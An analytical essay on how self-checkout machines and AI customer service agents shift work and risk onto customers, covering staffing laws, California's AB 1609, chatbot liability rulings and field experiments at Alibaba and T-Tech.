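Walmart removed its self-checkout machines from three New Mexico stores in autumn 2023, according to Fortune. At some other stores, it reserved machines at certain times for Walmart+ subscribers and its delivery drivers, which helped those users but sent everyone else to the remaining lanes. Costco was responding to non-members using borrowed cards at the machines. Five Below, a discount chain, was responding to people not paying, and wanted staff to handle every purchase in the stores with the highest stock losses.

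By late 2026, retailers had become less interested in buying new machines. *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a survey of 340 retailers in which 36% planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven points from a year earlier. The survey appears on the website of Toast, which sells competing kinds of shop technology. Lower investment doesn't have to mean that retailers are removing machines, since some may already have enough. *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* (Broderick, 2026) reports that more than half of transactions go through the machines where shops offer them. That is compatible with the machines' 41% share of sales, because people tend to use them for small baskets.

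### Laws that require staff

In September 2025, Long Beach in California became the first American city to regulate self-checkout lanes, according to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation*. Larger grocery and drug stores must assign one employee to every three machines and open a staffed lane before opening any machine. Shoppers may take at most 15 items to a machine and can't use one for locked-up goods or anything that requires identification. Cal Peculiarities (2025) adds that the employee watching the machines can't have other duties that interfere with that job.

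The table shows where similar rules stood in the second half of 2026.

| Place | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | One employee per three machines; 15 items | In force since September 2025 |
| Costa Mesa, California | Nearly the same | In force since April 2026 |
| Santa Ana, California | Nearly the same | In force since June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | One staffed lane per three machines | Enacted June 2026, starts 1 January 2027 |
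| San Francisco | One cashier per three machines | Proposed October 2026 |
| San Jose, California | Staffing ratio and at least one staffed lane | Under consideration, September 2026 |
| Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City, Anaheim | Various limits | Pending in mid-2026 |
| Connecticut, Washington state | Various limits | Died when the 2026 sessions ended |

Most of these entries come from *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), a guide for employers. *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts* (Hughes, 2026) describes the San Francisco proposal, and *聖荷西或開灣區先例 擬限制自助結帳通道* (2026), from the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報), covers San Jose. PYMNTS's *Self-Checkout Rules Could Reshape Store Tech Spending* (2026) lists Tennessee and Oklahoma among the other states that have considered bills.

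Rhode Island requires staffed lanes as an alternative to the machines, whereas Long Beach requires staff to watch them. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), a grocery store running six machines needs two cashiers, and anyone watching the machines must have no other duties. The rule applies from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and at least one staffed lane must be accessible to disabled customers. The act addresses forced use by making the number of staffed lanes grow with the number of machines. It sets no item limit, so shoppers who like scanning a full trolley can still do so.

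The fines look too small to make stores comply. A first violation brings only a written warning. After that, the daily fine is four hours' pay at the store's highest hourly rate for clerks, up to $500. At a rate of $20, a store that goes without one cashier for twelve hours saves $240 in wages and is fined $80. The stronger deterrent is another clause, which makes failure to comply within 30 days of a notice an unlawful act under the state's consumer protection law.

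Megan Cotter, one of the sponsors of Rhode Island's limits on grocery self-checkouts, had earlier proposed a 10% discount for self-checkout users, but that bill died in committee. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), she and her co-sponsor cite cashiers' jobs and customers' frustration, particularly among the elderly. A New York bill for the same discount also failed to leave committee in 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Lawmaker proposes self-checkout discount* (2026). Lawmakers have so far been more willing to require shops to employ staff than to require them to give a discount to customers who do the work themselves.

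The first results come from Long Beach, where 10 of 13 affected stores had closed their self-checkouts completely and the others had restricted them, according to a city memo of August 2026 reported by Donegan in *Monday Morning Coffee*. Managers reported longer queues and complained about the 15-item limit, because bottle deposits and individually counted fruit can add to the total. Labour groups told the city that the law had lightened workloads, improved service and made stores safer. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the memo as reported includes no measured waiting times.

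Still, staffing costs could explain why stores would close the machines. Suppose a shopper takes twice as long as a cashier to scan the same goods. Three busy machines then do the work of one and a half cashiers, but the store must pay one employee to watch them. It saves half a cashier's wages at peak times and nothing when the shop is quiet, and it still has to maintain the machines. If one person watches six machines, as the grocery workers' union told LAist sometimes happened, the machines do the work of three cashiers and the store saves two cashiers' wages at peak times. The ratio of one employee to three machines probably removed most of that saving, along with a service that many shoppers chose to use.

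A ban on understaffed machines could still be worth its cost if it cut theft and errors enough. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association told LAist that it would not, because employers generally discourage staff from intervening in thefts. But staff can deter theft just by being nearby, and they can also help confused shoppers. The 2026 shrink study found lower losses where supervisors were better trained, which supports having attentive staff, but it didn't test a fixed ratio of one to three.

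California's statewide proposal, SB 442, would have combined a 15-item limit with a staffed lane. Its findings, printed in CalMatters' *SB 442* (2025), include shrink rates of 3.5% at machines and 0.21% at staffed tills. These figures come from Grabango and are too high to be typical. The bill's better argument is that many Californians can in practice reach only one grocery store, so they can't protest by shopping elsewhere. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, and its two-year session has since ended.

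Such a law could instead limit how long customers wait. California did this for customer service chatbots in an act the governor signed in September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Under a queue limit, a shop could use cashiers or machines, whichever worked better. Inspectors would find queues harder to check than the number of open lanes, which may be why lawmakers chose to count lanes and employees.

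### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the limits of AI service

Companies have made similar partial reversals after replacing service staff with AI. Klarna is the best-known case, and people often cite it as proof that AI service failed. In February 2024 the company said its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven, that repeat contacts had fallen by 25%, and that satisfaction scores matched those for human staff. It expected the assistant to raise profit by $40 million that year.

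If all of that were true, customers would have gained more than Klarna did. At the same monthly rate, the assistant would hold about 27.6 million conversations in a year, so Klarna would gain about $1.45 from each. A customer who saved nine minutes, valued at 25 cents a minute, would gain $2.25. That is a best case, because an AI agent tends to get the easy questions, which a person would also have answered in less than the average eleven minutes. The drop in repeat contacts matters more, since it suggests that the assistant solved problems rather than just ending conversations quickly.

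In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. Later that year, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the hiring. Klarna had hired people to handle what the AI did badly while giving the AI more of the other work. The satisfaction scores it published in 2024 did not reveal the quality problem, perhaps because an average over millions of simple queries can hide poor handling of difficult ones.

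Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not considered all the relevant business factors, and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

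The bank and the union may both have been right about call volumes, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows for other reasons, such as a new product or a billing error. The bank's mistake was to assume that it needed fewer staff because the bot was handling some of the calls. It corrected this because overtime cost it money and its employees had a union that could go to a tribunal. Callers on hold had no similar way to put pressure on the bank, and neither the bank nor the union published how long they waited.

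Other companies have expanded AI service without going back to staff. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said in 2025 that the software company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, and that customers rated AI and human conversations about equally. Salesforce sells AI service agents, so it has a strong reason to report success, and equal ratings don't show whether the AI agents handled equally difficult problems. But its customers are businesses that can complain effectively, and they would probably have noticed a sharp fall in quality.

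Amazon's checkout-free supermarkets show how hard it can be to tell whether automation has removed the work. Shoppers took goods off the shelves and left, while cameras and sensors worked out the bill. According to TechSpot, Amazon dropped the system from its grocery stores after admitting that it had passed the cashiers' work to remote staff in India. Amazon disputed that description, saying that the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked a minority of purchases. Either way, shoppers did less work than at a self-checkout. If the system was too expensive, shoppers may have lost a service that was better for them than its replacement.

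### What a reversal proves

A company's return to staff is fairly good evidence that its costs rose or its sales fell, or that it feared they would. It doesn't prove that customers had been losing time or that they are better off afterwards. The self-checkout machines that Dollar General removed may have been quick for honest shoppers, and managers of the Long Beach stores that closed theirs say the queues are now longer.

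The lack of a reversal is even harder to interpret, because a company loses nothing directly when its customers lose time. Suppose a shop earns a gross profit of $5.90 on a $20 basket, about Dollar General's 29.5%, and a machine saves it a net 20 cents a basket. The machine costs each shopper two extra minutes, worth 50 cents. The shop still keeps the machine unless it loses more than f of its baskets, where

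0.20 × (1 − f) = 5.90 × f

which gives f ≈ 3.3%, or about one basket in thirty. If one shopper in fifty leaves, the machine still pays. The threshold is low enough for competition to stop the worst designs, since few shops can afford to lose even 4% of their sales. But it is also small enough for a manager to miss, because the weather, prices and a new rival nearby can easily move sales by that much. Shrink is easier to see. It appears in the stock count, store by store, and Dollar General could trace it to individual purchases at the machines.

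Companies tend to correct the problems they measure. A chain that loses a lot of stock to theft and error changes its checkouts within months, but a chain whose customers wait an extra two minutes may never learn of it unless someone times them. When a chain keeps its machines, outsiders can't tell whether it has missed such delays or whether the machines are good and customers like them.

If a company hasn't announced a return to staff, that is better evidence that customers accept its automated service when they can easily leave. When a grocer has kept its self-checkout machines for years with another shop across the road, its customers could have switched any week, and enough of them stayed. Most AI service agents work for companies that are harder to replace, such as banks, insurers and phone companies, so their silence is much weaker evidence.

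## How an AI service conversation shifts work and risk to the customer

A customer who can't easily leave her bank or phone company has to settle problems through whatever service it offers, which is increasingly an AI agent. A self-checkout leaves the scanning to the shopper, but an AI agent can do the job itself. If it has access to the company's records, it can find and refund a wrong charge at any hour after the customer types two sentences. She still has to check the result and appeal if it is wrong. This is usually much less work than scanning a trolley of groceries, but it can take hours when the agent makes a mistake.

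### One conversation from request to closure

Suppose the customer with the $40 charge on her phone bill opens the company's chat at eleven at night. She signs in, types "I never ordered this", and gets a reply within seconds, whereas a clerk couldn't have helped her until morning. Signing in also shows the company who she is. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, points out that proving identity over the phone can require uploading documents and waiting for follow-up messages. The point is fair, though the groups made it while arguing against a duty to offer phone service.

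The agent then has to work out what she means. "I never ordered this" could refer to a subscription she forgot, a purchase by her child, or fraud, and the company probably has a different rule for each. If the agent doesn't understand, she has to rephrase, which is annoying, but she knows that something has gone wrong. A confident misreading is worse because she has to notice it herself. For example, the agent may explain how to cancel the subscription from next month, which won't return the $40 she has already paid.

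When a customer disputes a charge, an AI agent that can see her bill can find the charge without her help. If it can't see the bill, she has to copy out her account number, the date and the amount, all of which the company already has. The company's record may also be wrong. If it wrongly shows that she agreed to the service in May, she has to persuade the company that she didn't, though a human clerk would probably ask the same of her.

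Next, the agent either takes an action or gives the customer an answer. She can easily check an action such as a refund, because it shows up on her account with a date and an amount. To check an answer such as "this charge is non-refundable", she has to find and read the company's terms, which may take longer than the whole conversation. Letting the agent issue refunds therefore also saves her some checking.

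A customer who disagrees with the answer may have to ask for a person several times, search for a hidden option, wait, and then repeat her story if the AI agent passes nothing on. At eleven at night, she probably has to come back the next day. Some customers give up at each of these points, whether or not the company intended it. Companies such as Alibaba have begun to run field experiments on handoffs.

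The conversation closes when the customer says thank you or stops typing, and either ending can raise the company's automation rate. She still has to check next month's bill and start again if the charge is there. A saved copy of the chat helps a lot then, because without one her word is the only evidence of what the agent told her.

### How good the agent has to be

Whether all this beats phoning a clerk depends on how often the agent succeeds and how hard it is to get past when it fails. Let a be the minutes a customer spends with the agent, h the minutes it takes to settle the problem with a person, including the queue, and r the extra minutes she spends finding that person and explaining again after the agent has failed. If the agent solves a share p of problems, the average customer spends

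a + (1 − p) × (h + r)

minutes, compared with h if she goes straight to a person. The agent is quicker on average if

p > (a + r) / (h + r)

The table uses invented times of 3 minutes with the agent and 12 minutes with a person.

| Extra minutes to reach a person after the agent fails | Share of problems the agent must solve to save time on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 10 | 59% |
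| 30 | 79% |
| 60 | 88% |

If customers can quickly get handed off to staff, even a mediocre AI agent saves them time, because a failed attempt takes only a few minutes. The agent has to be very good to save them time if the handoff is hidden or slow. A company can therefore make the same software better or worse for its customers just by changing how easily they reach staff.

Some customers are worse off under any of these designs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, someone with an unusual problem that the agent will never solve spends 17 minutes instead of 12. She would be better off asking for a person at the start, if the company lets her.

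The formula also assumes that customers notice when the agent has failed. If the agent solves 80% of problems and a failed attempt adds two minutes, the average customer saves 6.2 minutes, worth $1.55 at 25 cents a minute. But if 4% of customers accept the wrong refusal of a $40 claim, the average loss is $1.60, more than the time saved is worth. Clerks also refuse valid claims, so a fair comparison would count only the agent's additional wrong refusals. If the agent refuses fewer valid claims than the clerks did, customers gain money as well as time.

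### Who pays for a wrong answer

An AI agent can cost a customer money by promising something the company won't honour or by refusing something it owes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots filling gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for those answers.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day in November 2022 when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way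 tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them untrue or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt's failure to read the linked page did not defeat the claim, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.

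The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and the tribunal's fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision add up to damages of C$670.88, but the tribunal made two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Neither party had a lawyer who might have caught the errors.

The ruling settles less than its fame suggests. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, and a company with clear contract terms and a better-prepared defence might do better than Air Canada, which said its terms protected it but never produced them. Moffatt could also point to tickets bought because of the chatbot's answer. But a customer whom an agent wrongly tells that she has no claim usually buys nothing and stops asking. She is still entitled to her money, but she may never learn that, and she has no broken promise to show a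 tribunal.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two best-known doctors as medical specialists. The clinic said that the software worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such claim. But after the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter, and the court took this as evidence that the clinic controlled what the chatbot told people. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the German ruling was not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to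 Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. One of its examples is an agent that fails to apply the company's extended returns period when it decides on refunds. The regulator expects someone with suitable experience to review its refund conversations regularly and correct the agent quickly. A company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

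Putting the loss on the company makes economic sense. Suppose it takes a customer five minutes, worth $1.25, to check an answer against the company's terms. With $40 at stake, checking is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 3% chance of being wrong. Most customers will sensibly trust an agent that is right 98% of the time, so its wrong answers will go unchecked. The company can correct a wrong statement once and protect every customer who would have heard it, as the German clinic did.

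But a company can be liable without paying promptly. Moffatt recovered the money 15 months after first asking for it, following a long correspondence and a formal claim. The tribunal's fees came to C$125, which would put off almost anyone who had lost $40. For small sums, the German route is more useful, because a consumer association sued and no individual customer had to prove a loss. Regulators can also act without individual claims, and the threat of a fine based on turnover gives a company a reason to fix errors that no customer would take to court.

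### California's right to a person

A customer who thinks an AI agent is wrong needs a person to appeal to, preferably before going to a tribunal. California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue to let customers living in California ask for a human on every customer service platform, at least during regular business hours. A business can comply by recognising an ordinary spoken or typed request or by offering a menu choice.

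The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or book her an appointment within one business day. After she reaches a person, it must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It may not present a chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

The act's 15-minute requirement doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and businesses don't have to open channels they don't already offer. The act covers only paid services, so it leaves out free apps. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are phone and water services that comply with the state's utility rules. The act may therefore not help the customer disputing a $40 phone charge. It also wouldn't help her at eleven at night unless her company staffs its service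 then.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each late connection is a violation, a thousand of them could cost a company almost $10 million. If a prosecutor treats a month of bad service as a single violation, the maximum is $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

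While the bill was before the legislature, its opponents won much of what they asked for. The table compares later versions with the March version, as Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) and CalChamber describe it.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, with good-faith effort | 15 minutes or an appointment, with good-faith effort |
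| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Largest penalty | $10,000, for repeated failures | $10,000 for any violation | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Phone service | Required | Unclear | No new phone line needed |

Under the April text, a customer who asked for a person could choose between connecting as soon as possible and booking a later time. Under the final text, the company makes an effort to provide one or the other, so it can offer everyone only an appointment. An appointment could still be better than holding for half an hour, since the customer can do something else until the call comes. But she has to be free when it does, and if she misses it she may have to start again.

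The definition of "good faith" also changed in companies' favour. A business meets the standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. CalChamber had asked for nearly this wording. The wording gives a company that staffs its lines sensibly a defence when a storm or a billing error doubles the number of calls, but it also lets a company argue that a long queue is reasonable at its level of staffing.

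### The arguments over AB 1609

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur called his bill the most popular one he had that session, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Its main backers were unions. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a coalition of them argued that chatbots get stuck in loops, give boilerplate answers and make people miss hours of work, and that being unable to reach a pharmacist could harm someone's health. The unions also had jobs to protect. CWA, the communications workers' union that sponsored the bill, presented the new law as part of its fight against AI replacing workers. Guaranteeing customers a person on the line also means some work for CWA's members, though that doesn't make the complaints about loops any less true.

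The committee cites a 2024 survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Among that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait eleven minutes or more, which together is less than a quarter of everyone surveyed. So most people prefer a person when the wait is short, but most would use an AI assistant rather than wait as long as AB 1609 allows. The survey came from a company whose head was writing about customers' dislike of chatbots. AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, so customers today might be even less willing to wait.

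This suggests that the act will matter most to people the agent has already failed to help, since someone with a simple question has little reason to wait 15 minutes in a queue.

CalChamber objected mainly that time limits make staff hurry. Hurried employees may skip identity checks, which helps fraudsters, or answer complicated questions carelessly. The group also warned that new staff need longer on each call, and that companies would raise prices to cover the cost of more staff. The risk of rushing is real, but it applies less to the final act than to earlier versions, because the final act limits how long customers wait but doesn't limit how long a conversation lasts. Staff would feel pressure mainly if a company met the limit by hurrying calls already in progress instead of hiring or booking appointments.

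Answering more calls would probably add only a modest cost for companies of this size. If a company with $500 million in revenue had to answer 200,000 more calls a year at $5 each, it would spend $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. That could still be a noticeable share of profit for a grocer with thin margins, and companies would pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices.

CalChamber also argued that businesses have no incentive to make people wait longer than necessary, because they don't want dissatisfied customers. It weakened this argument in the same letter when it asked lawmakers to leave out prospective customers, explaining that they can go to a competitor while existing customers can get support from only one source. This lack of choice is why competition does so little for someone disputing a bill, and it is the best argument for the law.

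The trade group Internet Works, also quoted by the committee, argued that if offering a chatbot triggered a duty to provide human support, companies might drop the chatbot and leave customers with help pages and forums. The final act mostly avoids this problem because it covers large businesses whether or not they use AI. It also excludes free services, which had been among the group's main worries.

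The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that demand for service rises and falls, and that chatbots are useful largely because they absorb the peaks. Appointments partly answer this objection, because they let a company move calls from a busy Monday to a quieter Tuesday. The group also objected that the bill did not require companies to record how long customers wait, so prosecutors would have to prove delays from complaints alone. The final text does not require these records either. A short monthly report of waiting times would cost a company almost nothing, because its phone system already records them.

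The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, with either people or AI. That would be a better aim than measuring wait times, and it would let a company with an excellent AI agent employ fewer people. It would also be harder to enforce, because anyone can time a queue, but a company can decide for itself that a problem is resolved.

Neither side said much about what the human representative can do for the customer. The act doesn't require representatives to be able to issue refunds, so the Indian call centre whose first-level staff could not give them would meet its terms. It also doesn't require the AI agent to pass on the conversation, so a customer may reach a human in 14 minutes, explain everything again, and learn that someone else has to decide. The one-hour limit on total waiting includes queues for escalation, which gives the customer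 some protection against a long chain of transfers.

Software companies may fix part of this for commercial reasons. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to human agents into their AI service products. Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that a person finishes, which makes it cheaper for its clients to transfer customers. But Zendesk earns more when its software finishes the conversation, so its clients should check that the software actually resolved the customer's problem.

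### Rights to a person elsewhere

California had already adopted a narrower rule for food delivery, AB 578, which took effect in January 2026. Delivery platforms must refund customers when an order never arrives or is the wrong one. If a platform's automated system can't deal with a customer's concern, the customer must be able to reach a person. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline interprets this to mean that companies may still automate, as long as customers have another way to settle disputes.

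The food delivery law specifies the outcome of a complaint as well as the process for handling it. A customer whose food never arrived is owed a refund, so the chatbot or human agent has little to decide. This works because the facts are simple. A law could hardly list the right outcome for every disputed phone bill or insurance claim, so AB 1609 regulates access to a person without dictating the decision.

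European Union Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans or insurance bought online. When the seller uses online tools, such as chatbots or automated advice, to explain a contract, consumers can request and obtain human intervention. They have this right before signing, and afterwards only in justified cases.

The European rule helps a customer about to take out a loan she doesn't understand, when a mistake could cost her thousands and she can still back out. AB 1609 helps mainly after the sale, when the customer depends on the company to fix a problem. The European rule would help with a wrong charge on an existing account only if the case counted as justified.

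None of these laws takes AI service away from customers who like it, which is sensible because most people choose the machine when the wait for a person is long. A right to reach a person costs companies little when the AI agent works well, because few customers use it, but a lot when the agent works badly. The right therefore gives companies a reason to improve the agent, provided that customers can easily reach a person.

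### When customers bring their own AI

Customers can also use outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, which those in Gartner's survey were about three times as likely to use for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. Such a tool can do much of the work that a company's agent leaves to the customer, such as spotting a strange charge on a bill, finding the clause in the terms that covers it, drafting the complaint and comparing the company's answer with its published policy. In the example of the five-minute check, an assistant that does the reading in a few seconds makes even a $40 answer worth checking.

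An outside tool has no authority over the account, so the customer may be tempted to give it her login to let it act for her. Sharing the login adds a risk of losing money or private data.

Customers also bear losses from an outside tool's mistakes that they may not bear when a company's own chatbot is wrong. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a customer that an airline accepts bereavement claims after travel, the airline has made no such statement, so the reasoning in Moffatt's case would not apply. She would have to claim against the maker of the tool. A recent German case shows that such makers can be liable to businesses. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for false statements about businesses in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the legal protection for search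 engines did not cover them. The businesses had complained about damage to their reputations, and the case leaves open what a misled customer could recover. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google will challenge the judgment and that Google says most of its summaries are accurate.

If outside tools do become able to argue with companies at length, some companies will find it harder to hold down refunds through hassle. In the earlier example, a hundred customers were each wrongly charged $40. Sixty each spent half an hour, worth $10, getting their money back, and forty gave up. If an assistant cuts each customer's effort to three minutes, worth $1, nearly all of the hundred should persist. The company would then refund close to $4,000 instead of $2,400, and customers would spend time worth about $100 instead of $600.

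The same assistant also makes false claims easier to file. A company that relied on the wait to discourage them would have to ask for evidence instead. Honest customers can often supply it with little trouble when software collects the documents, and they would then be better off. A company that refuses to deal with automated callers would put the work back on its customers.

Other callers may also lose time. An AI that phones on a customer's behalf can stay on hold for hours at almost no cost, and people who make their own calls have to wait behind it. If such AIs became common and were available only to paying subscribers, like the Grok bot that negotiates bills, everyone else would wait longer than before. AB 1609 doesn't settle which callers have priority. It defines a customer as a natural person living in California and doesn't mention software that asks for a human on a customer's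 behalf.

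## Field experiments on AI customer service

Company announcements such as Klarna's are a poor guide to how well AI agents serve customers, because the AI tends to get the easier questions. A randomised experiment avoids this because the company gives the AI to randomly chosen customers or workers. The questions are then much the same in both groups, so a large difference in results must come from the AI.

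The conclusions a trial can support also depend on the service the comparison group received. Most companies test a new AI agent against the bot it would replace, which helps them decide whether to switch bots. Measuring the effect on customers who used to reach a clerk requires a comparison with clerks, and few companies have published one.

### Alibaba's AI agent against its own staff

The most detailed comparison of AI with human workers comes from a trial Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, by five researchers, one of whom works at Alibaba, covers 647 remote workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent it had built that May, and the other 345 answered every chat themselves. The AI started on 15 August, so the researchers could measure how each worker's results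 changed after that date and compare the changes between the groups.

The AI took only chats about standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. It looked up the order, asked questions and followed the same written procedures as staff. A worker watched each of these chats and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs also handed chats to the worker, one when a request went beyond the AI's abilities and the other when a customer seemed frustrated.

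In the chats the AI could take, average length fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 on a five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the AI did not materially change how often problems were solved, but this is a little generous, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The safest reading is that repeat contact rose slightly or not at all. Human staff didn't do especially well either, since about 43% of all the chats in the study led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

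Chats that the AI couldn't take were 1.8% shorter when the worker had the AI, and customers rated them 0.091 higher, probably because workers with the AI switched away to other customers less often. The improvement was small, but there were 16 such chats for every one the AI could take. Ratings across all chats did not change significantly.

If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the AI's category reached about 18% of chats. The threshold may be higher in practice, because an AI that handled more chats would also free more staff time. A company that looked only at the AI's conversations would miss this benefit to everyone else.

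### What happened at the handoff

The researchers then sorted 11,069 of the AI's chats by how they ended and matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the AI had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the matched chats differed.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length, as reported | Length, converted | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
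| Handed over because the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Handed over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |

The two length columns differ because the researchers estimated effects on the logarithm of chat length and read the results as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. An estimate of −0.646 means the chat took e^−0.646, or 52%, of the usual time, so it was about 48% shorter. The same conversion changes the 16.8% fall for all the AI's chats to 15.5%.

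Customers handed off to a person only because their request was too hard for the AI lost some time but were as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. Those who were frustrated before the handoff spent 50% longer in the chat, gave much lower ratings and came back more often.

That 6-point rise probably overstates the harm the AI did. Alibaba assigned the AI at random, but customers could become frustrated for other reasons. The researchers matched each frustrated customer with one who had started in a similar mood, and most of those matches presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would also have lost patience with a person. The same problem biases the comparison in favor of chats that the AI finished alone, because those went smoothly while some of their matches turned out to be difficult. This makes the low ratings of the AI-only chats more striking.

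Workers also made less effort with frustrated customers. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 after other handoffs. They replied more slowly and took less initiative. The researchers suggest that people try less hard when they think a conversation can't be saved.

Pay may also be part of the explanation. The researchers report that workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but their pay for chats in the AI's category depended only on the number they handled. A worker who calmed an angry customer in one of those chats earned nothing extra. Alibaba could test this explanation cheaply by paying the bonus on both kinds of chat.

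Timing probably matters as well. The monitoring program usually detected frustration late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own judgment did so earlier, and their customers came back less often, if anything. But workers chose which chats to step into, and may have picked the ones they could fix.

### Other comparisons with human staff

T-Tech, a Russian technology company, ran the published trial that comes closest to comparing how often AI and people solve customers' problems. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates the software support staff use, replies to customers, and passes a step to a person when its confidence is low. For a week, T-Tech used the system to serve one group of about 15,500 customers and gave another group ordinary human service.

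The system completed 45% of sessions without staff, and staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Trained evaluators scored random samples of chats from 0 to 100, without knowing who had handled them, and found no significant difference in quality. If they scored 400 chats a day from each group, as the design suggests, they would probably have detected a gap of about two points.

This is good evidence that a company can save staff time without giving worse answers. It doesn't show how a fully automated service compares with human staff, because staff still took part in more than half the sessions. The score also covers tone and grammar, so it doesn't measure only whether problems were solved. T-Tech recorded how long its staff spent, but not how long customers spent. Sessions in which the customer stopped replying counted as automated, whether the customer was satisfied or had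 given up.

T-Tech also compared sessions that a person had to approve before they ended with sessions that the system could end on its own. Dropping the approval step cut staff time from 188 to 150 seconds per customer, again with no significant change in the scores. The system used a small language model from 2024, so a current model would probably need less help.

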